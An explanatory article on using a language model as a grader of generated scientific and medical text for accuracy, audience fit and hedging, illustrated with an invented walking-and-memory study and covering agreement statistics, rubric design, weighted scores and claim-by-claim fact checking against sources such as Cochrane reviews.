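# Using a second AI model to grade scientific accuracy, audience fit and hedging in generated text

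## Background: a model that grades scientific text

Language models write summaries of clinical trials, plain-language versions of journal abstracts and answers to patients' questions. Expert checking of such text is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a second language model to check it. The first model is the generator and the second is the grader, also called a judge or, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score*, an autograder. The grader receives the generated text, a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what each score means, and usually the source (the paper, abstract or set of documents that the text reports on). It returns a score or a label, often with a few lines of explanation.

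A model grader is simple to set up. UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a page of software documentation, describes a ready-made function for which a developer supplies a prompt template, grading instructions, a pattern for extracting the grade from the reply, and the name of one or more models. The method has spread quickly in medicine. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 134 studies that used a language model as a grader on healthcare tasks.

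### Three judgements and an invented study

A grader can check at least three qualities of scientific text. Accuracy is whether the statements match the source. Audience fit is whether the vocabulary, explanation and detail suit the intended readers. To judge hedging, the grader checks whether the wording claims as much as the evidence allows and no more. A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that weakens a statement, and a booster is a word such as "clearly" or "proves" that strengthens one. A sentence that claims more than its evidence supports is an overclaim, and one that claims less is an underclaim.

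An invented study illustrates the differences. Suppose researchers followed 412 adults aged 60 to 75 for 18 months. Daily walkers scored 1.8 points higher than the others on a 100-point memory test that combined tasks in episodic memory (memory for events). The 95% interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, was 0.3 to 3.3 points. The study was observational, meaning nobody told the participants whether to walk. Healthier people may both walk more and remember better, so the result shows that walking and memory are associated but doesn't establish the cause. The following five summary sentences for patients are also invented.

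- (A) "The study demonstrated that walking improves memory in older people." Plain words, but an overclaim: "demonstrated" and "improves" assert a proven cause.
- (B) "The study suggested that older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory." Plain, true to the source and as strong as the evidence allows.
- (C) "Ambulatory activity was associated with higher episodic-memory composite scores." True and suitably cautious, in vocabulary that few patients know.
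- (D) "It is unclear whether walking and memory have any connection." Plain, but an underclaim: the study did find a connection, and the interval excludes zero.
- (E) "The study, of 800 adults, suggested a link between walking and memory." Plain and well hedged, with the wrong number of participants.

A single overall mark would not help an editor much, because C needs translating, E needs one number corrected, and A needs different verbs. Accuracy and hedging do overlap, however. A strict accuracy check would also fail A, because nothing in the source supports "improves".

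Real text can also score well on one judgement and poorly on another. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which teams built systems to rewrite biomedical abstracts for the public. In the 2024 round, expert raters judged 19 submissions on 400 abstracts. The most accurate submission scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy but 48.8 for simplicity, the second-lowest simplicity score in the contest. Another scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, so high accuracy does not require such a large loss of readability.

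A model can fail to hedge properly even when told to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

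*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against scoring claim strength separately. Annotators with biomedical training compared machine summaries of medical evidence with the conclusions that human reviewers wrote. One set of questions covered the direction of the effect (did the treatment help, harm or do nothing?) and another covered the strength of the claim. Six systems ranked in the same order on both, and Wang and colleagues suggested that future annotators could drop strength. That may be reasonable for ranking systems by their averages, but it would not work for grading sentences, because A and B report the same direction and differ mainly in strength.

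### Why counting shared words does not work

Before they used models as graders, researchers had long scored generated text by counting words. The usual metric for summaries, ROUGE, needs a reference text, normally written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the generated text and the reference share. In its common form, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so it runs from 0 to 1. Other versions count shared pairs of adjacent words, or measure the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

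With sentence B as the reference, sentence A shares five words with it ("the", "study", "that", "older" and "memory") and scores 0.42. Sentence E, which has the wrong sample size, scores 0.38, and sentence D, which underclaims, scores 0.17. Sentence C contains no error but scores lowest, at 0.08, because the only word it shares with B is "memory". The score is even more misleading for an edited version of B. "The study proved that older adults who walk daily will have much better memory" differs from B in three words and scores 0.79. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that the method gives every part of a text equal weight, though a few words may carry most of the meaning.

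Published tests support this. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) compared five versions of a system that summarises randomised controlled trials. Their ROUGE scores were about equal, but when a physician read 100 summaries from each version, the number with moderate to strong factual agreement with the reference ranged from 34 to 54. Nearly all the summaries were fluent. In Wang and colleagues' data, ROUGE scores barely correlated with the annotators' judgements of the direction of the effect (0.007) or the strength of the claim (−0.035), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The system with the best ROUGE score ranked last of the six on both judgements.

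Word-overlap scores tracked expert judgement poorly even when Ondov and colleagues used four human rewrites of every abstract as references, which allowed for some of the many forms a good summary can take. For the next round, they stopped writing references and spent the money on human raters. Part of the trouble may be that ROUGE earned its reputation on news stories, which *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) describes as very different from scientific papers.

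Automatic measures designed for a narrow task do better at that task. Wang and colleagues built one that compares only the populations, treatments and outcomes mentioned in two summaries, and its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with annotators' judgments of those elements. Replacing the word count with a language model doesn't guarantee better grading either. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets and found that model graders were clearly better on fluency and coherence. But on a set of long scientific papers, the graders' accuracy scores had a rank correlation of −0.35 with human ratings, so summaries that people considered more accurate tended to get lower scores.

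### The 2023 origin

Several groups had tried using models as graders before Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 questions and showed them in pairs to 58 people, mostly graduate students, and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each judge picked the better answer or declared a tie. On the opening question of each conversation, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

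The 85% figure became the standard argument for the method, but it describes preferences between chatbot answers, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes merge accuracy, relevance and creativity into one choice. If a reader and a grader both prefer the confident tone of sentence A to the caution of B, their agreement counts as a success in this kind of test. A grader of scientific text should therefore be compared with expert labels, meaning the judgements of qualified people, on each criterion separately.

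### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a grader each read the same 100 summary sentences and flag the overclaims. Each flags 10 sentences, five of which the other also flags.

| | Expert flags | Expert passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 5 | 5 |
| Grader passes | 5 | 85 |

Precision is the share of the grader's flags that the expert confirms, here 5 of 10, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the expert's flags that the grader also finds, also 0.5. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.5. Raw agreement looks far better because the two raters gave the same verdict on 90 of 100 sentences.

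Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of items at random will both pass an item 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both flag it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. For an observed agreement of 90%, that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A grader that passed everything would also agree with this expert on 90 sentences, but its kappa and recall would both be 0. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) gives a medical example, in which a model that always reports a rare disease as absent has high accuracy but is useless in practice.

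*ContextAdapt* (2026) reports similar figures for two commercial models, which agreed on 90.8% of the answers they both graded, with a kappa of 0.453. Human raters can also agree often but have a much lower kappa. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators agreed on fluency in 87% of cases (kappa 0.52) and on the direction of the effect in the human-written summaries in 90% (kappa 0.85). Presumably most of the summaries were fluent, so annotators were likely to agree on fluency by chance. The published numbers imply chance agreement of about 73% for fluency and about a third for direction.

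Chance and the exclusion of ties can both inflate a grader's percentage agreement with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 newer graders on the 2023 chatbot comparisons and found raw agreement with people of 79% to 85%, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their percentages omit the items that people called ties, which probably explains more of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. On the same assumption, the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues measured with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49, close to what Norman and colleagues found.

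Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, as kappa does, but can be used in more situations. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a grader that, on 320 summaries, had an alpha of 0.64 with experts on consistency with the source and −0.42 on fluency. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case, so the grader may have marked them down for missing capitals when the experts did not.

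In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) rejected kappa in favor of Scott's pi, a similar measure that calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled verdicts. The two measures are equal when both raters flag equally often, as in the table above. Thakur and colleagues also found that graders with a pi above 0.80 could still give a model a total score up to five points away from the human one. Nor does agreement on totals guarantee agreement on individual items. The expert and the grader in the table would both report that 10% of the sentences are overclaims, while disagreeing about half of the ones they flagged.

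F1 misleads when the thing to be flagged is common. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could spot medical answers that left out something important, using criteria written by clinicians. In one dataset, GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.76. But 77% of the answers were incomplete, so a grader that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 0.87. The paper also compared the reasons for the verdicts, which none of these measures cover. When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases.

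## What the grader is given and how it forms a score

A grading call is a single request to a model. For a lay summary of a study, a developer might write a program that puts six things into the request:

1. the generated text, clearly separated from the instructions
2. the source, or the parts of it that report the methods and results
3. a description of the readers, such as "patients with no scientific training"
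4. the rubric
5. an instruction to reason before giving a verdict
6. the output format.

The grader can't judge audience fit without the third item, because sentence C from the walking study ("Ambulatory activity was associated with...") would suit neurologists. The fifth item puts the reasoning before the score. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so reasoning can influence a score only if it comes first. Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a complete prompt of this kind, which asks for a rationale and then a choice among five described levels. The reply must be in JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read. *GIM* (2026) goes further and gives its graders a fixed template for the reply, so that no grade is lost to bad formatting.

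Developers can also let the grader answer "cannot assess" and show it a few texts that people have already marked. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software for building graders that supports both. "Cannot assess" would be the right answer about sample size, for example, if the source excerpt never gives one. With five marked examples, a grader of university chemistry answers made the right decision 80.7% of the time, up from 78.0% with none.

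### A sample rubric

The rubric below is invented for the patient summaries of the walking study.

| Score | Accuracy (ignore how strongly claims are worded) | Audience fit (patients with no scientific training) | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every fact matches the source | Readers can follow every sentence | Every claim is as strong as the evidence allows |
| 4 | One detail is imprecise but not misleading | One unfamiliar word, clear from context | A minor claim is slightly too strong or too weak |
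| 3 | One minor fact is wrong | Unexplained terms slow readers down, but the main point is clear | The main claim is slightly too strong or too weak |
| 2 | One important fact is wrong, such as the number of participants | Unexplained terms hide the main point | The main claim is much too strong or too weak, such as calling a clear finding uncertain |
| 1 | The main finding is wrong or invented | Only specialists could follow the text | The text presents an unproven cause as proven, or denies a finding |

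Sentence B, which is well hedged, gets 5 for accuracy, audience fit and hedging. Each of the other sentences gets 5 on two of these criteria and a lower score on the third. A claims that walking improves memory and gets 1 for hedging. C uses jargon and gets 2 for audience fit. D calls the connection unclear and gets 2 for hedging. E gives the number of participants as 800 instead of 412 and gets 2 for accuracy.

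The note at the top of the accuracy column stops one fault from lowering two scores. *GIM* has a similar rule that each criterion should be clear and measurable, test one thing and not depend on the others. A score of 2 in the hedging column doesn't show whether the text claims too much or too little, so the output format should include a direction as well as a number.

It is less clear how detailed the level descriptions need to be. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores vary less when the prompt was reworded, but hardly improved the grader's ability to tell better texts from worse ones.

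### With or without the source

Without the source, a grader can't detect the error in sentence E, because 800 is as plausible a number as 412. It can't properly judge sentence A either, because a randomised trial might have justified "improves". It can still judge audience fit, and leaving the source out of that call saves money. For news summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* similarly supplied the article for every criterion except fluency.

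A developer can also give the grader a reference answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends including one that deserves full marks, which made scores more accurate and more stable in its tests. For summaries, this means paying an expert to write a reference summary for each source. The grader still needs the source, because a summary may correctly report something the expert left out.

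### One text or two

A grader can score each text alone or compare two side by side. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested both methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was already known. They ran each side-by-side comparison twice, swapping the order, in case the grader favoured the first or second position. GPT-4o chose the better answer 90.5% of the time side by side and 88.0% when it scored each answer separately. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was less accurate side by side (68.6%) than when it scored the answers separately (79.3%).

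Comparing texts is a natural way to choose between two generators or two drafts. It is less useful for checking a summary before publication, because the better of two texts may still be bad. If a grader prefers D to A, a patient who reads D still gets a summary that claims less than the evidence supports.

### Yes/no questions and longer scales

Yes/no questions, such as "Does the text say or imply that walking causes better memory?", could replace the hedging column. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested yes/no criteria and criteria with ordered levels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, answered a yes/no question about factual accuracy correctly for 87% of conversations. On four ordered criteria, it chose the correct level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

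That is a weaker argument for yes/no questions than it looks, because two raters are far more likely to agree by chance when there are only two possible answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, one of the criteria with levels. The second figure gives partial credit for near misses, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The better argument for yes/no questions is that an editor can act on the answers, though one question can't separate a slight overclaim from a gross one.

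The evidence on the length of the scale is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively. On the 25 summaries in the set, agreement was much lower, at 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567, and the differences between scales may be noise because the sample is so small. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of grader and dataset, and every range gave the best results at least once. A five-level scale is a reasonable default, mainly because a developer can describe each level of hedging in words, which would not be possible with a hundred levels.

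### One call or three

The grader can apply all three criteria in one call, or the program can make a separate call for each. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. For example, Sentence A is easy to read, which might raise its hedging score.

Model graders show some halo, but perhaps no more than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 graders with human essay raters. In one analysis, the graders showed more halo than the human average. In another, which used two sets of essays with two human raters each, no grader showed more halo than the worse of the two humans. The paper concludes that such comparisons depend heavily on how halo is measured.

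A direct test found little difference in accuracy between grading the whole rubric in a single call and using a separate call for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three inexpensive graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek both ways on about 5,000 judgements from nine sets of human-labelled text. Of the 27 comparisons, 23 showed no significant difference. The single call was more accurate in two, by about 6 points, and separate calls were more accurate in the other two, by about 5. The single calls cost 18% to 45% less. Individual verdicts changed more often between the two set-ups than when the same request was repeated. For the three criteria here, one call is probably good enough to start with, and a developer who has expert labels can check whether separate calls do better.

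### RAND's comparison of five methods

Developers often assume that a more elaborate grader will be a better one. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested that assumption with five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one call containing the instruction, the task, a description of each score and the response format.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding an expert role, decision rules and examples.
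- **List of items:** the grader checks each required element in its own call and answers 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy tries different versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error.

The last two need marked examples to learn from. Expert marks are scarce, so Dev and colleagues had one model write answers of a chosen quality and a second model check the scores.

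They ran the methods on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and compared the scores with those of experts on four benchmarks: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. Error is the average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 means being one point out on average. The results for GPT-4.1 are below, with a dash where a method was not tried.

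| Method | School essays | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on all four benchmarks. On essays and biology answers, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but on the other two benchmarks the elaborate methods did much worse. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the prompts to peculiarities of the synthetic examples. On the DNA logs, four of the five models had the same error after optimisation, 0.188, which suggests that the new prompt pushed them towards the same scores regardless of the log's contents.

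The table's comparison within one model is better evidence about the method than the report's headline figure, which is that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. The baseline graders were weaker models using the same single rubric, so that figure is weak evidence about the method.

The biology answers were a partial exception. Their rubrics could list up to 22 required items, and checking these one by one helped the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. But the same method increased the error of all five models on the DNA logs.

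The models are now old, and each benchmark had only one overall expert score per text, so the study can't show whether accuracy, audience fit and hedging are best graded together. It does suggest starting with a plain rubric and adding steps only if they bring the grader's scores closer to experts' scores.

### Scores weighted by probability

Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Normally the program sees only the token that the model outputs. If it can also read the probabilities, it can calculate an average:

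weighted score = Σ (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a grader gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. The weighted score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1. For a second text the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 3.7. The most likely score is 4 for both, so a program that reads only that score would rate the texts equally. In practice the model also gives a little probability to tokens that aren't valid scores, so the program rescales the probabilities of the valid scores to add up to 1 before calculating the weighted score.

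The same method works for yes/no questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75, which a developer can tell apart from a "yes" that scores 0.99.

Weighted scores usually match human judgement better than the most likely score does. In the tests on pairs of chatbot answers, Wang and colleagues found the weighted score more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the graders scored each answer separately, weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Part of the gain came from breaking ties, because GPT-4o's most likely scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. Liu and colleagues also found weighting helped in most of their tests.

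Weighting works less well when the grader is told to reason first. Once a model has written an argument for a 4, it puts nearly all the probability on 4, so the weighted average is close to 4 as well. In the same experiments, GPT-4o's scores were much less spread out after reasoning, and when the program used weighted scores, graders were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning did help small models pick the better of two texts.

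Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones don't seem to gain much from extra reasoning either. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort of their three graders from medium to high, overall accuracy hardly changed, while the cost rose by between 25% and 108%. They did not test the graders with reasoning switched off. A written reason is still useful to an editor, who can check it against the source, though it may not be the real cause of the score.

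Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, but a developer can approximate the weighted score by running the same call several times and averaging the scores, at several times the cost.

### What the stated score leaves out

Even a weighted score may miss some of the information a model holds about a text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* studied two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as they graded news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score, then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that activity. They trained the probe on 1,280 summaries and tested it on another 320.

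The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the grader's own score did in seven of eight cases. On coherence, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen. On fluency, it rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen. The gains on relevance were small and could be due to chance.

The probe learned from expert ratings and the graders saw none, which could make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on the graders' output alone. It did better than the stated scores but worse than the probe trained on internal activity. So some information about quality doesn't seem to reach the score, but the study doesn't show that the models use that information when they grade.

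On consistency, the criterion most relevant to scientific accuracy, the probe improved agreement from 0.53 to 0.69 for Qwen but reduced it from 0.64 to 0.56 for Gemma. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a large set of expert ratings, so for now it is better suited to finding out why a grader fails than to everyday grading.

### Combining the three scores

Averaging the three scores into one can hide a serious fault. Sentence E gives nearly double the study's actual size and scored 2 for accuracy, but it scored 5 for both audience fit and hedging, so its average is 4.0. Sentences C and D also average 4.0, as would a text with three 4s and no serious fault.

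An average treats the criteria as interchangeable, so easy reading makes up for a wrong number. Weights reduce this problem: if accuracy counts three times as much as each other criterion, E falls to 3.2 and C rises to 4.4. But good marks elsewhere still offset part of the error. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* also allows penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. A large enough penalty for a wrong number brings the total down to zero whatever the other scores are.

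Skipping missing scores can also inflate the average. If the grader returns "cannot assess" for accuracy and the program leaves that criterion out, a text with full marks for audience fit and hedging gets a perfect average even though nobody has checked its facts.

The alternative is a minimum pass mark on each criterion. A publisher might require at least 4 for accuracy, 4 for hedging and 3 for audience fit, and count "cannot assess" as a fail. Under that rule, B passes and the other four sentences fail, and the criterion each one fails shows what needs work. The average can still help rank the texts that pass.

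Setting a pass mark for each of the three criteria also makes the grader more likely to reject a good text, because it can be wrong on each one. If it wrongly fails 5% of good texts on each criterion, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of good texts will fail at least one.

The right pass mark also depends on how strict the grader is. When Overton told a grader to be "harsh, but fair", its average coherence score for the same texts from one model fell from 4.86 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, so a typical text would have gone from passing to failing a mark of 4. There were no expert scores to show which set of grades was more accurate. A publisher should therefore set pass marks based on how the grader scores texts that experts have accepted or rejected, and recheck those marks whenever the prompt or model changes.

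## Checking scientific accuracy claim by claim

A single accuracy score can tell an editor that a summary contains a mistake, but not where it is. To locate it, a grader can check each statement separately. The standard version of this method comes from *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues split long texts into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and calculated the percentage that a trusted source supported. The procedure now usually has four steps:

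1. Split the text into atomic claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own. "They scored higher" might become "Daily walkers scored higher than the other participants on a memory test."
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim. If the source is short, the grader can read all of it.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
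4. Calculate factual precision and factual recall.

Factual precision is the share of the text's claims that the source supports. To measure factual recall, someone first lists the facts the text should contain, and the grader then calculates what share of them appear in it. Both measures describe the generated text, unlike the precision and recall of a grader's flags, which describe the grader.

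### Grading sentence E

Sentence E from the walking study, "The study, of 800 adults, suggested a link between walking and memory", contains two atomic claims.

| Atomic claim | Evidence in the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The study included 800 adults | Researchers followed 412 adults | Contradicted |
| The study suggested a link between walking and memory | Daily walkers scored 1.8 points higher on a memory test | Supported |

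The factual precision of E is therefore 1 out of 2, or 0.5, and the editor can see which number to correct.

Recall depends on which facts the editor lists. Suppose the editor lists four: daily walking is linked to memory, the walkers had better scores, the difference was small, and the study can't establish a cause. Sentence E mentions only the link, so its recall is 1/4, or 0.25. Sentence B ("The study suggested that older adults who walk daily may have slightly better memory") includes all but the last fact, so its recall is 0.75. If another editor left that fact off the list, B's recall would be 1.

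A summary can have perfect precision and still omit the main finding. For example, a summary might read, "The study followed 412 adults aged 60 to 75 for 18 months. They took a memory test scored out of 100." The source supports every claim, so precision is 1.0. But the summary omits what the study found, and its recall is 0. A developer who chooses between generators on precision alone may pick one that leaves out the main findings.

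### Health conclusions graded against Cochrane reviews

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to AI agents, models that can search the web and read papers before they answer. The agents had to write a paragraph answering a medical question that a Cochrane review had already addressed. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which collect and weigh the available studies on a question. A filter on the agents' web searches hid the reviews so that the agents could not copy the answers.

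The grader checked each agent's claims against the review to measure precision. For recall, the list of facts came from the conclusions that the review's authors had written. The precision formula has an extra penalty for contradictions:

factual precision = (share of claims supported) × (1 − share of claims contradicted)

Under this formula, sentence E's precision falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If its false claim had been about something the source doesn't address, such as the country where the participants lived, the score would have stayed at 0.5.

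Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. Jung and colleagues used one model to split and rewrite the sentences and a cheaper one to remove irrelevant and duplicate claims. Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting claims and judged 96.4% of them faithful to the original sentence. In one failure, the model turned a sentence reporting that "some studies" had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin into a broader claim of an association. In another, it kept a statement about lymphoma risk but dropped the figures that showed how uncertain the risk was. A grader that sees only the extracted claim could mark down the generated text for an overclaim it doesn't contain, so it is safer to show the grader the original sentence as well.

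To validate the grader, two doctors labelled 129 claims for the precision task and 119 facts for the recall task, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. Each label took the doctors about six minutes. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, was the best of the three graders tested and took about two seconds per claim.

| | Precision task | Recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two doctors | 69.1% (kappa 0.519) | 83.2% (kappa 0.658) |
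| Average agreement between the grader and each doctor | 69.5% (kappa 0.512) | 85.4% (kappa 0.695) |
| Grader's accuracy against the final labels | 83.0% | 90.3% |

The grader agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, which is encouraging, but the doctors disagreed on almost a third of the precision labels. Against the final labels, the grader was wrong on about one claim in six for precision and one in ten for recall. The true error rates are probably a little higher, because Jung and colleagues tried about 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the precision task and chose the best one using the same labelled claims. The best set-up used no extra reasoning. With the same prompt, a high reasoning setting cut the grader's average F1 across the three labels from 0.837 to 0.706.

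The grader made two typical errors. It sometimes missed that different medical terms meant nearly the same thing. One agent wrote that antibiotics do little for "longer-term symptom duration" in children with acute rhinosinusitis, and the review reported no benefit for "persistence of symptoms" in closely related conditions. Both doctors accepted the claim, but the grader rejected it because the wording differed. The grader also tended to read literally where experts could reasonably disagree. One claim was that extra rehabilitation "may provide" added benefits after a stroke. One doctor thought the hedge made the evidence sufficient, but the other doctor and the grader did not.

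Both errors lower the scores of good text and may penalise a generator that paraphrases freely more than one that stays close to the usual terms. This affects how to interpret the results, which were poor. The best agent in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a factual F1 of 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 on a later set of reviews.

Most of the lost precision came from claims that the review neither supported nor contradicted. For o3-deep-research, the grader labelled 45.0% of claims as supported, 48.7% as not supported and 6.3% as contradicted. Claims labelled "not supported" may still be true. The grader had only each review's abstract and plain-language summary, while the doctors could consult the full review. An agent may also have reported a sound study that the review did not cover.

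To check the whole procedure, Jung and colleagues submitted the review authors' own conclusions as answers and got an F1 of 0.95. A high score is therefore possible, but this was an easy test for the grader because the answers used the same words as the reference. An expert who reached the same conclusions in different words would probably score lower.

Of the conclusions written by o3-deep-research, 73.1% contained at least one contradiction. Each conclusion had about 30 claims, so even a small rate of grading errors could inflate this figure. If a grader wrongly labelled 2% of claims as contradicted, and the mistakes were independent, it would find at least one contradiction in about 45% of conclusions that had none. The share of individual claims contradicted is less sensitive to such errors.

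### Types of subtle error

The label "contradicted" covers mistakes that need different corrections, so some graders use more specific labels. *ScienceJudge* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that won a contest in checking AI-generated scientific paragraphs sentence by sentence. The contest had one label for supported sentences and four for errors. The examples below are invented for the walking study. The scores are F1 on the researchers' own test set for three setups: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 with instructions on how to tell similar errors apart, and the full system, which combines the votes of seven graders.

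| Error | Example | Why it is wrong | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | "Daily walkers scored higher on an attention test." | The test measured memory | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Scope too broad | "Adults of all ages who walked daily scored higher." | The participants were 60 to 75 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Contradiction | "Daily walkers scored lower than the others." | They scored higher | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
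| Unsupported cause | "Walking improved memory by increasing blood flow to the brain." | The study didn't establish a cause or measure blood flow | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The instructions made a large difference, especially for unsupported causes, so a developer using these labels should define each one and explain how it differs from similar ones. Excessive scope and unsupported cause also overlap with the hedging score, because a sentence can have some support and still be worded too strongly.

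The full system had the most trouble with plain contradictions, but these were the rarest errors, with only about 20 in the test set, so its score on them is imprecise. Cai and colleagues also used this test set to tune the system, which makes all its scores somewhat optimistic. In the contest's two official rounds, the system's average F1 across the five labels was 0.57 and 0.91, so performance varied greatly with the test material.

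To train four of the seven graders, the researchers created extra examples by changing one detail in a correct sentence, such as the number of the figure it cited. Before this training, the model had passed five sentences that cited the wrong figure or table, presumably because their scientific content was plausible. Afterwards it caught all five. A developer can test a grader in the same way, with little effort, by inserting one known error into each of a set of expert-approved sentences and counting how many the grader finds. Some alterations will not work as intended. When Cai and colleagues checked 100 of their altered sentences, 94 clearly contained only the intended error.

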